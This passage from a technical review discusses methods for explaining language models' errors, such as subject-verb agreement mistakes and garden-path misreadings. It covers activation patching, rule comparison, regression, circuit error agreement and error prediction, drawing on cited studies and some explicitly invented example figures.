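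If the same is true of nouns and verbs, moving "drives" along u could fail even though a misreading caused the error. Patching is a useful second test because it replaces the whole state. The state at "guides" in "The ship that the player guides" could come from "The ship that he guides", where it has to be a verb. The donor sentence also brings in other information, such as the pronoun, so the experimenter should do the same with "owns" and subtract the result:

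[D(guides) − D(guides, patched)] − [D(owns) − D(owns, patched)]

A clearly positive value would mean that the part of the state that depends on the ambiguity pushes the model towards "have". As with the single direction, the replacement should be made in the early or middle layers, though which layers matter may differ between models. In two of the models Ding tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, replacing the states of "the deer" only in the upper half of the layers had no effect.

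Both studies also give evidence on whether questions can show what a model has understood. In Gemma-2-2b, Hanna and Mueller found almost no overlap between the features that affected the next word and those that affected the answer to a question about the sentence. Many of the features that affected the answer simply favoured "yes" or "no". Ding found that sentences with a stronger trace of the abandoned reading did not lead to more wrong answers about who hunted the deer. An agreement error is an error in predicting the next word, so the states involved in that prediction are better evidence about the error than the answer to a question.

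### Experiments on nouns and verbs

The main experiments in Hanna and Mueller and in Ding concern whether a noun is the object of one verb or the subject of another. "The bill" and "the deer" are nouns in both readings, and neither study tested a word that could be a noun or a verb. According to Zhou and colleagues, the garden-path types with the most data from human readers are these two and a third, in which a verb such as "brought" may be a participle. This may be why researchers also test models on them. The findings make it plausible that a model keeps a noun reading of "drives" active alongside the verb reading, but they are not evidence that it does.

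A brief search found one study of internal states that uses noun-verb sentences. For one analysis, *Priors in Time* (2025) used GPT-5 to write 50 garden-path sentences like "The old man the boat" and divided each into subject, verb and object. It then compares how similar the studied model's internal representations of these parts are. If the model treats "man" as a verb, its representation of the word should resemble that of "the boat" more than that of "the old". But similarity is weak evidence of how the model reads the word, because Scott and colleagues found that similar states can still lead to different predictions. These sentences also have no second verb that must agree with a subject, so they can't connect a misreading to an agreement error.

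An experiment on the ship sentence could also try to distinguish the two versions of the explanation, in which "drives" either interferes with the subject "ship" or forms a new subject, "player drives". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* offers a starting point. It set single neurons in GPT-2 to the values they would have had if the subject had switched between singular and plural, and measured how the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms changed. The results pointed to two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent.

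If the model takes "player drives" as the subject of "have", the subject and verb are adjacent, so the neurons of that mechanism should contribute to the error. If "ship" remains the subject, they should contribute much less. The researcher would first have to check how these neurons behave with a real attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets". They may respond to any plural noun right before the verb, even one that isn't the subject, in which case the researcher couldn't use them to tell the two versions apart.

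## Comparing rival rules against the whole pattern of errors

Companies offer many language models only as a service that returns text or probabilities, so outside researchers cannot change the models' internal states. They can still test an explanation of a model's errors by stating it as an exact rule and comparing the rule's answers with the model's over many kinds of input. This method works for any type of word and for tasks other than agreement.

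### Writing a rule as a function

A rule in this sense is a function, which takes an input and returns an answer. For agreement, the input is the beginning of a sentence and the answer is "singular" or "plural". If r(x) is the rule's answer to input x and c(x) is the correct answer, the rule errs on the set

E(r) = {x : r(x) ≠ c(x)}

A model that followed r exactly would fail on every input in this set and succeed on all others. Both predictions matter, because a rule can cover all of a model's errors and still predict many errors the model never makes.

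A function must return an output for every input, so writing a rule as a function forces the researcher to settle details that an informal explanation leaves open. "The verb matches the word before it" doesn't specify a form when that word is "usually", which is neither singular nor plural, so the rule in the example below defaults to the singular. To write the noun-verb explanation as a function, the researcher must also decide which verbs count as nouns and whether the misread noun is an attractor or a subject.

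The table compares three rules with a model's error rates, which are invented. Answers in bold are wrong.

| Beginning | Most recent noun | Preceding word | Any plural noun | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | singular | singular | singular | 1% |
| The key to the cabinets | **plural** | **plural** | **plural** | 24% |
| The keys to the cabinet | **singular** | **singular** | plural | 18% |
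| The keys to the cabinets | plural | plural | plural | 2% |

The any-plural rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it gives the right answer after "The keys to the cabinet", where the model is wrong 18% of the time. The other two rules are wrong on exactly the two beginnings the model has trouble with. But they are wrong every time, while the model gets 76% and 82% right, so it can't always be following either rule.

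### Rules that the data cannot separate

The most-recent-noun rule and the preceding-word rule give the same answer in all four rows. When two rules agree on every input tested, the results cannot show which one a model uses. Statisticians say that such rules are not identifiable from the data. Testing more sentences of these four types would measure the four error rates more precisely, but it would not distinguish the rules.

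The researcher needs a sentence type on which the rules disagree. Adding "usually" before the verb provides two.

| Beginning | Most recent noun | Preceding word |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets usually | **plural** | singular |
| The keys to the cabinets usually | plural | **singular** |

Both beginnings are worth testing. If the model made few errors on the first, it might be using the preceding word, or the extra distance might have weakened the attractor. Frequent errors on the second would be much better evidence for the preceding-word rule, because the most-recent-noun rule gives the right answer there.

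It can also be hard to tell which rule produced an error when the rules are computer programs. In the coloured-grid puzzles, LeGris and colleagues found programs that reproduced 49% of the wrong human answers they had retained, with a median of two different programs for each distinct wrong answer. In one case, the first program replaced a search for the rarest colour with a fixed colour, and the second also changed a selection step. Both drew the same grid as the person. To tell them apart, a researcher could run both programs on new grids until their outputs differed, then give that grid to the person.

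For 1.7% of the answers they could model, LeGris and colleagues found a program that was correct on every example the person had seen and differed from the official rule only on the test grid. These people may have reasoned correctly from examples that fit both rules.

Some rules work differently but usually give the same answer. A network could choose a singular verb because the subject is singular, or because nothing in the sentence is plural. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) investigated this in the LSTM language model of Gulordava and colleagues by dividing the score of each verb form into contributions from the words and from constants built into the network. The scores of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject but those of singular verbs did not, and they concluded that the network treats the singular as a default. Its answers to ordinary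 sentences would not have revealed this. A noun with the same singular and plural form, such as "aircraft", could test for it through behaviour, since only the default rule clearly favours a singular verb after "The aircraft". The result would also depend on how the noun was used in the training text.

### Mixtures of rules and regression

Since the invented model follows neither rule all the time, the researcher might describe it as a mixture. If the model follows rule k on a share πₖ of sentences, its error rate on sentence type t is

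P(error | t) = Σₖ πₖ eₖ(t)

where eₖ(t) is 1 if rule k errs on that type and 0 if it does not. Suppose the mixture contains the correct rule, the most-recent-noun rule and the any-plural rule. Only the most-recent-noun rule errs after "The keys to the cabinet", so its share is 18%. Both of the faulty rules err after "The key to the cabinets", so their shares add up to 24% and the any-plural rule has 6%. The correct rule has the remaining 76%. The mixture predicts no errors on the other two beginnings, close to the actual 1% and 2%.

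The three rules fit the errors well, but a single rule about nearby nouns would fit equally well if plural attractors misled the model in 24% of sentences and singular ones in 18%. The good fit is therefore not evidence that the model contains three separate rules. The data are also not enough to tell how much of the 18% is due to the most recent noun and how much to the preceding word.

An error share of 18% means that the model fails on 18 out of 100 different sentences of this type. It cannot mean that the model applies a rule at random each time, because a model's probabilities for a given text are fixed. Something must distinguish those 18 sentences from the other 82, and finding that difference may lead to a better rule.

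Regression is a more flexible approach, in which each feature of a sentence raises or lowers the chance of an error:

log [P(error) / (1 − P(error))] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the most recent noun differs in number from the head, and x₂ is 1 if the preceding word does. The weights b₁ and b₂ are supposed to measure how much each feature matters.

Suppose that each of the two features is 1 in half of 1,000 sentences, and that they have the same value in 975 of them. In those 975 sentences, weights of 1.0 and 0.2 give the same predictions as weights of 0.2 and 1.0, because only the sum matters. How the regression divides the effect between the features therefore depends only on the other 25 sentences, and a few odd ones could reverse the result. The features have a correlation of 0.95, so the uncertainty of each weight is about 1/√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2 times as large as it would be with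 no correlation. The regression can therefore predict errors well even though its separate weights mean very little. Adding "usually" to half of the sentences would help far more than collecting more sentences of the same kind, because it would make the features vary more independently.

The same caution applies to regressions on ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) related models' predictions during training to word frequency, the probabilities of sequences of up to five words, and similarity of meaning. It concluded that these simple features largely account for the models' behaviour, though some variation remained unexplained even in the smallest models. But a common word is likely to follow many other words, so frequency and sequence probability are correlated, and the overall fit is better evidence than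 the weight of any one feature.

### How the rules change during training

A model may follow different rules at different stages of training. Michaelov and Arnett used ten versions of each model size, each with a different random starting point and data order, so they could check that a pattern did not come from one unusual run. For "is" and "are", the first two stages they describe correspond to simple rules.

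| Beginning | Always "is" | Match the preceding word |
|---|---|---|
| The athlete | right | right |
| The athletes | wrong | right |
| The athlete near the bike | right | right |
| The athletes near the bikes | wrong | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | right | wrong |
| The athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong |

If a model switches from the first rule to the second, its accuracy should rise on two of these types, fall on one and stay the same on three. Michaelov and Arnett found this pattern between roughly steps 128 and 512 of training, before accuracy began to improve on all types. If every type counts equally, the switch raises average accuracy only from 50% to 67%, even though the model's answers change on half of the types.

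The early preference for "is" could come from a general bias towards singular verbs or from the word's frequency. Other verbs can distinguish these two rules because their plural form is usually more common. In the models' training text, "is" was 2.5 times as frequent as "are", but "admire" was nine times as frequent as "admires". The models initially preferred the plural for these verbs, which supports the frequency rule. The exception noted earlier also fits this rule, since "stimulate" is only about twice as frequent as "stimulates", the smallest ratio among the 15 verbs other than "be". One verb is weak evidence, but the frequency rule predicts that the initial preference will be stronger when the ratio is larger, which someone could test across many verbs.

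The models went through the same stages later in training when the singular form consisted of two tokens. To predict the second token from the noun, a model has to look two tokens back instead of one. Michaelov and Arnett connect this delay with earlier findings that models first learn the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples.

The scoring method can create the appearance of a rule. When Michaelov and Arnett averaged the log-probabilities of the two tokens instead of adding them, the singular form scored higher almost regardless of the subject after the early stages of training. A researcher who used only the average might have concluded that the models always choose the singular for these verbs.

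Because the study was exploratory, the researchers think it may be premature to draw strong conclusions before someone tests more specific predictions. The beginnings with "usually" would provide one such test.

### Similar error rates from different causes

In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018), Linzen and Leonard gave people and LSTMs the same sentence beginnings. They recruited 384 people to choose between "is" and "are", and trained the LSTMs to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural.

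The errors were alike in some respects. Attractors caused errors in both people and networks, and plural attractors after singular subjects caused more errors than singular attractors after plural subjects. The error rates could also be similar. The networks with 1,000 units were wrong 24% of the time in their hardest condition, which apparently used beginnings such as "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers". The paper gives an error rate of 22.6% for people when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun in a relative clause.

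People made slightly more errors when the attractor was in a prepositional phrase, like "singers" in "The demo tape from the popular rock singers", than when it was in a relative clause, while the networks made far fewer. People also chose the wrong verb about 7% of the time when there was no attractor, probably because their attention lapsed. The networks made no such errors in the analysis, but Linzen and Leonard had left out five of the 32 sets of sentences because the networks had trouble with them even without an attractor, mostly because of rare words.

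The second experiment shows how results from one set of sentences can fit two different rules. In "The bird that ate the worms near the trees", "worms" misled both people and networks, but "trees" by itself had little effect on either. "Worms" is nearer to the subject and comes right after the verb of the relative clause, and either property might explain why it is the stronger attractor.

Linzen and Leonard separated the two by reversing the order, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms". The networks still ignored "trees", although it was now nearer to the subject, and their error rate more than doubled. They were therefore responding to the noun in the relative clause. Linzen and Leonard conclude that people respond to the noun nearer to the subject, and so behaved like the networks for a different reason, but they did not test people on the reversed sentences. Their conclusion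 about people rests partly on an earlier experiment with phrases like "the threat to the presidents of the company", in which the noun nearer to the subject was the stronger attractor.

Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks had learned to predict short relative clauses. They tested this with sentence beginnings of different lengths, from "The lion that the tigers" to "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb should be plural, to match "tigers". If that verb is "ate", the verb after it should be singular, to match "lion". As the clause grew longer, the networks made more errors on the first verb and fewer on the second. General difficulty with longer sentences would not explain the decrease on the second verb. Both changes would occur if each extra word made a network more likely to treat the clause as finished.

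This rule does not explain the ship sentence. A network that treated the clause as unfinished after "The ship that the player drives" would match the next verb to "player" and so still predict a singular verb.

### Word overlap in judging inferences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the method to a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is. They suspected that models answer "yes" whenever the second sentence repeats enough of the first, and wrote three versions of this rule. BERT, trained on a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI, got 84% right on the usual test. The table shows its accuracy on new pairs that meet each rule's condition.

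| The rule answers "yes" if the second sentence is | Example where this is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

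Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Readers need to consider the two columns of accuracies together, because a model that always answered "yes" to pairs like these would be nearly perfect in one and near zero in the other. People also found the sentences hard. Paid participants answered 76% of them correctly, but they did about equally well whether the answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so the rules do not explain their mistakes.

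Every complete grammatical unit is also an unbroken stretch, and every unbroken stretch is made of words from the first sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore separated the rules by leaving the narrower cases out of the broader test sets. A model that used only the grammatical-unit rule would fail just that rule's set, while a model that used the word rule would fail all three. BERT failed all three, which points to the word rule, but it did not follow that rule strictly. It got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the second sentence only swapped the subject and the object. A model that used only the words would treat the two cases alike.

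The training data did little to push the model toward a better rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in MNLI that supported the word rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those, the first sentence contained a negation that the second did not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the word rule.

When the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in their test to the training data, BERT got essentially everything right, but it may have learned new shortcuts. In further experiments, they left some sentence types out of the added examples. When they left out examples in which a passive sentence entailed the second sentence, BERT got 0% of such cases right, apparently because it had learned to answer from the passive form alone. The same happened when they left out examples in which a passive sentence did not entail the second sentence.

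Different training runs can also lead to different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on the same task 100 times. The versions all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples in which the subject and object were swapped. A rule inferred from one run may therefore be wrong for another run of the same model on the same data.

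Recent work still finds this weakness in BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on pairs where the word rule fails. A method that finds such shortcuts and reduces the model's reliance on them raised the second score to 54.3%, about what guessing would give, though this score varied widely between runs.

### Many partial rules in arithmetic

In these examples, each rule gives a complete answer to every input, but a model may instead combine many rules that each narrow the answer only slightly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found this in models of 6 to 70 billion parameters that solved problems like "226 − 68 =". They looked at single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. One neuron in Llama3-8B was most active when the result was between 150 and 180, and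 it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to properties such as an even first number. Together, such neurons could make 158 the most probable answer, although no single neuron determined it.

Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules by comparing the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems to which a rule should apply. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they counted the neuron as following the rule. By this standard, they could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations. But a 60% threshold allows many mismatches, and some neurons fitted several rules. The researchers also defined the types of rule themselves, and acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model.

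Comparing problems that meet a partial rule's condition with those that do not can expose the rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on matching problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone because it shows that the neurons contribute to the right answers. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the correct answer.

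They then tested two explanations of the model's errors on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the data did not support the explanation that too few rules apply to the difficult problems. The matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on average when the model was wrong, which fits the second explanation, that their support is too weak. The difference was small and the sample modest, so the second explanation is better supported than the first but not established.

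### Sentence patterns tied to a topic

A model can also rely on parts of speech without misreading any of them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies models that associate a sequence of parts of speech with a topic. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both follow the sequence adverb, verb, name, participle, and the paper reports that one model answered "France" to both. The suspected rule is to give the topic's usual kind of answer whenever the sequence is familiar, even if the words make no sense.

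They compared this rule with several others by predicting which questions a model following each rule would still answer as before. A model that had memorised that Paris goes with France should give that answer in any sentence pattern. A model that had memorised whole questions should succeed only with the original wording. A model that relied on words typical of the topic should still give the expected answer when words were replaced with synonyms, but not with antonyms or random words. A model that relied on the sequence should still give the expected answer with antonyms and random words, but should do much worse when the question used another topic's sequence.

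To control what the models had learned, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 examples, with one sequence for each type of fact. These results are for the largest instruction-tuned version, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Topic's own sequence | Another topic's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| original | 94% | 40% |
| synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| antonyms | 93% | 56% |
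| random words | 13% | 24% |

The first three rows fit the sequence rule, because reversing the meaning barely changed the score, while changing the sequence changed it a lot. The last row does not fit, since the rule predicts a high score for random words in the topic's own sequence. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore a striking example but not a typical one. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on meaning when a sentence is no longer fluent. The unchanged words could also explain the high score with antonyms. "Where is Paris undefined?" changes only one word of the original question, so a model could recognise the topic from the others. Replacing more words while keeping the sentence fluent would help separate the two rules.

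Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models without further training. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task on short messages, GPT-4o scored 69% with sequences they classed as belonging to the topic and 36% with others. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they do not know whether the model's training data included the examples they took the sequences from.

The way the researchers assigned sequences to topics also weakens the comparison. They had no access to the training data, so they treated a sequence as belonging to the topic if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as foreign to it if the model failed. A model that fails a question is likely to fail it again with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure. Some drop in accuracy would therefore appear even if the model did not use parts of speech. The OLMo-2 experiment avoids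 this problem because the researchers assigned the sequences to topics before testing the models.

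## Deciding whether an explanation of the errors is good enough

No simple rule is likely to match a model's answers on every input, so a researcher has to decide how close a match is good enough. The six checks below can help, and are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The explanation covers a stated share of the errors.
2. It predicts errors on new sentences.
3. It also predicts where the model succeeds.
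4. It gives the model's particular wrong answer.
5. Removing the proposed cause removes the error without harming other answers.
6. The result holds in other training runs and other models.

The last check is how general the explanation is. BERT can learn different rules in different training runs on the same data, so an explanation that holds for only one run may still be right about that run.

### Coverage and precision

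Coverage is the share of a model's errors that an explanation predicts. Precision is the share of the predicted errors that the model really makes. If M is the set of inputs the model gets wrong and P is the set on which the explanation predicts an error, then

coverage = |M ∩ P| / |M|

precision = |M ∩ P| / |P|

where M ∩ P contains the inputs that belong to both sets and the bars mean "number of". Suppose that a model gets 20 of 100 new sentences wrong, and that three explanations predict errors in different places. All the numbers are invented.

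| Predicts an error if the sentence has | Predicted errors | Real errors among them | Coverage | Precision | Successes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an embedded clause | 60 | 18 | 90% | 30% | 38 of 80 |
| an ambiguous verb with the subject's number | 15 | 12 | 60% | 80% | 77 of 80 |
| the verb "drives" | 4 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 80 of 80 |

The first explanation covers nearly all the errors, but mainly because it predicts errors in most sentences. Its precision is 30%, only slightly better than the roughly 20% expected from choosing sentences at random, which is the model's error rate. The last explanation is never wrong when it predicts an error, but it misses most of the errors. The second is the best of the three, though it leaves eight errors unexplained.

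Both measures depend on how precisely the explanation is defined. Wu and colleagues, who built the query tool Errudite, gave several experts the same description of an error type from a published analysis and asked them to find the matching errors. The experts' groups contained between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors.

The same study gives a real example of an explanation with some coverage and little precision. The model, BiDAF, answers a question by selecting words from a text. Four of the ten participants independently suspected that it often selects the wrong name of the right type, such as another person when the question begins with "who". Wu and colleagues found 192 such errors, 5.7% of the total. But the presence of another name, date or number of the right type hardly predicts an error. When the text contained one, the model still gave the exact answer 79% of the time, compared with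 80% for all questions whose answer is a name, date or number.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly selected words in the 192 errors with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases, which suggests that the competing name had caused those errors. So a feature can cause some errors even if it is usually harmless, and an explanation with low precision may only be missing a further condition. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) uses the same two steps for systems that identify relations between people or things in a sentence. It first checks a suspected cause on both correct and incorrect cases, then rewrites the sentences to remove it.

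### Circuits that reproduce successes but not errors

An explanation can predict that a model will fail without predicting what it will answer. Error agreement is therefore stricter than coverage, because it counts only the errors on which the explanation gives the same wrong answer as the model. The two are the same when there are only two possible answers, such as "has" and "have". Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the explanation also gives.

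*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that researchers propose as the explanation of how the network does a task. To test a circuit, they replace everything outside it with values that reveal little about the input, such as averages over other inputs, and look at the answers the circuit produces.

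The main task was to complete sentences like "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is "Sara", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 such prompts. The table shows how four circuits performed when the rest of the network was replaced by averages. The first consists of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. Automatic methods found the other three, which consist of connections between components.

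| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 attention heads, chosen by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| 402 connections (ACDC) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| 6,498 connections (EAP-IG) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| 256 to 268 connections (Edge Pruning) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The usual score doesn't reveal this weakness. On average, the hand-chosen circuit recovers 95.6% of the full model's preference for the correct name. It gives the same answer as the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a rule that always chose the correct name would match the model on 99.1%. When a model rarely fails, an explanation of how to do the task correctly can look like an almost perfect explanation of the model.

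The three automatic methods selected connections that kept the output probabilities close to the full model's, and they did not reward correct answers. They could still fit the errors poorly, because errors made up only about 1% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran one method with half of the total weight on errors. Agreement with the full model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, this change would reproduce about 245 more errors but lose over 7,600 correct answers.

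The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appeared when errors were common. The model Gemma incorrectly answered 38.4% of the difficult multiple-choice science questions used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's correct answers on new questions but only 54.4% of its errors.

Not every circuit had this problem. One task was to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, with 14 possible answers, and one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. But the gap between the two rates can also be small because a circuit reproduces correct answers poorly. For a hand-chosen circuit on the same task, the gap shrank from 41 to 8 percentage points when values from another input replaced the averages, mainly because agreement on correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.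 Researchers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

### Small margins and shifted scores

A circuit may fail to reproduce some of the model's errors because the model nearly got them right. The margin is the difference between the model's scores for its two highest-scoring answers. If the margin is small, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Since errors tend to have smaller margins than correct answers, a circuit could reproduce fewer of them without having missed any particular cause.

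To check whether small margins explain why a circuit reproduces errors less often than correct answers, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. In one test with a Llama model on science questions, the circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with matched margins, so small margins could explain the whole gap. They could not explain the gap on the name task, where the hand-chosen circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

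Small margins also make it easy to raise error agreement without explaining the errors. Suppose the model scores "Courtney", the repeated name, 0.1 points above "Sara", while the circuit scores "Sara" 0.2 points above "Courtney". If a researcher adds 0.3 points to the circuit's score for the repeated name in every prompt, the circuit will reproduce this error. It will also switch to the repeated name wherever the correct name led by less than 0.3, whatever caused the model's answer. Many of the model's errors are among these close cases, so the shift will reproduce some of them.

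An improved explanation should therefore reproduce more errors than a plain shift that loses as many correct answers. One attempted improvement failed this test. Replacing the rest of the network with values from prompts the model had answered incorrectly raised error agreement on the name task, but a plain shift reproduced at least as many errors.

Adding missing parts of the network worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would help the hand-chosen circuit reproduce the model's errors, and added 63 pairs of a head and a position in the sentence. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

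| | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Original circuit with a shift | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Extended circuit | 75.1% | 98.93% |

Random extensions with a similar structure reached between 17% and 41% error agreement, so the gain did not come merely from making the circuit larger. The chosen extension lowered correct agreement by 0.41 percentage points. In a further test on 5,200 prompts, the drop was 0.85 points, above the researchers' limit of 0.5.

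Zhang and colleagues do not report precision, but their results are enough to calculate it. The extended circuit gives the wrong name in 169 of the prompts the model gets wrong, but also in about 276 of those it gets right. Its precision is therefore 38%, compared with 16% for the original circuit and 14% for the shift. All three are far above the 0.9% expected from choosing prompts at random, but most of the extended circuit's wrong answers are still on prompts the model gets right.

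To find out how the added heads produced errors, the researchers studied the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. They replaced the information these heads took from the object ("bone" in the example) with information from the word "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases. The choice of name therefore depended partly on the object, but the experiment does not show which property of the object mattered.

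Zhang and colleagues regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that agreement on a single input is especially weak evidence because two very different functions can have the same value at one point. Testing on other kinds of input makes such coincidences less likely. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this by finding a circuit on one version of a task and scoring it on others. One method did poorly even when its circuits were scored on the version they were found on, with 17 of 59 scores below 0.3, where 1 would match the full model.

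### Plausible stories

A sceptic could object that people can find a plausible explanation for any error. If the network had chosen a plural verb after "The ship that the player chooses", someone might have blamed the ending -s, the embedded clause or the word "ship". Finding a plausible explanation based on "drives" is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is true.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such explanations are right. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which an image model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. The students described the kind of photograph the model seemed to get wrong, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on new photographs matching each description. They counted a description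 as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

Of the 136 descriptions that could be tested, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 35% when the photographs were a random selection of errors, and 49% and 73% when they were grouped by two programs that group similar errors. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups made by these programs.

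How well a description fitted the photographs did not predict whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in the programs' groups were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of those groups (61%). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs may show mostly failures from a category, even if the model does well on the category as a whole. Someone who reads only failed sentences has the same problem. The students also only had to say where the model fails, which is easier than saying why.

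The objection is much weaker if the researcher fixes the predictions before seeing the new results. For "drives", the researcher would write down which verbs count as ambiguous, which sentences the model should get wrong and how large the effect has to be. Coders who do not know the model's answers can then classify the sentences. A false explanation can still succeed by luck, but each prediction that could have failed makes this less likely.

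The researcher should also test rival explanations on the same sentences. For example, *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* mentions that a model may expect a plural verb whenever a sentence contains several nouns, which would often be right for subjects like "the door and the window". In the ship sentence, "ship" and "player" would then be enough to produce "have", without any misreading of "drives".

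This rival explanation fits the 2016 data badly if it is treated as a general rule. Linzen and colleagues report that the network made errors in only 0.7% of sentences where the subject and the last noun before the verb were both singular, compared with 0.4% where no noun came between subject and verb. The rule predicts a plural verb in every sentence of the first kind, so it would be wrong about more than 99% of the network's answers there. It could still contribute to a few errors. Replacing "drives" with "chooses" would test this, because both nouns would remain.

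*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes one source of wrong verbs, which is misjudging where a relative clause ends. This cannot be the only cause here, because "ship" and "player" are both singular.

### Errors with several causes

Even careful predictions do not show that an error has a single cause. If either of two causes is enough to produce the error, removing one will not correct it. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the name that BiDAF had wrongly selected. In 29% of cases, the model gave a different wrong answer, almost always another name of the same type. Counting only corrected answers would have underestimated how often competing names cause errors.

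The name task provides clearer evidence of overlapping causes. Zhang and colleagues transferred two internal changes separately from the extended circuit to the original one. The first change alone reproduced 120 of the 137 additional errors, and the second alone reproduced 35. Those counts add up to 155, which is 18 more than the total, so at least 18 of the errors can be produced by either change alone.

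A cause may also act only in combination with another. Suppose a model makes the error only if an ambiguous verb comes immediately before the verb it has to predict. Replacing "drives" with "chooses" would then remove the error, but so would adding "every day" after "drives". Someone who tried only one of these changes might conclude that the ambiguity alone, or the position alone, causes the error. To discover the combination, the experimenter needs to test all four versions of the sentence, using each verb with and without "every day".

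Testing every combination of possible causes quickly becomes impractical. Three causes require eight versions of each sentence, and ten require 1,024. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they may miss one that nobody suspected.

### Predicting failures without explaining them

Some researchers try to predict when a model will fail without identifying the cause. This can be useful, for example, if a person can check the doubtful answers. Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, trained a second network to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. They state that their aim is to predict errors, not to explain their causes.

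The researchers deliberately trained the classifier to be inaccurate, so it was right on only 64.1% of one set of pictures. Among the 60% of pictures that the second network rated as safest, it was right 99.99% of the time. If the other 40% count as predicted errors, coverage is almost 100% and precision is about 90%. The classifier's own confidence worked nearly as well, with 99.3% accuracy on the 60% it was most confident about. A method can therefore have high coverage and precision without explaining the errors.

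Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, come closer to the subject of misread words. They predicted language models' errors on figurative expressions, such as idioms and metaphors, before the models had answered. Their predictors used the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the input, including their surprisal and how uncertain the model was about each next word. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage:

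F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

On a set of verb metaphors, a small neural network using three simple measures had an F1 of 0 when predicting whether the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model would fail. The new features raised F1 to 26.1% when taken from the whole sentence, and adding features from the marked expression raised it to 35.2%. The expression therefore contained some information about the model's failures, but not enough to predict them reliably.

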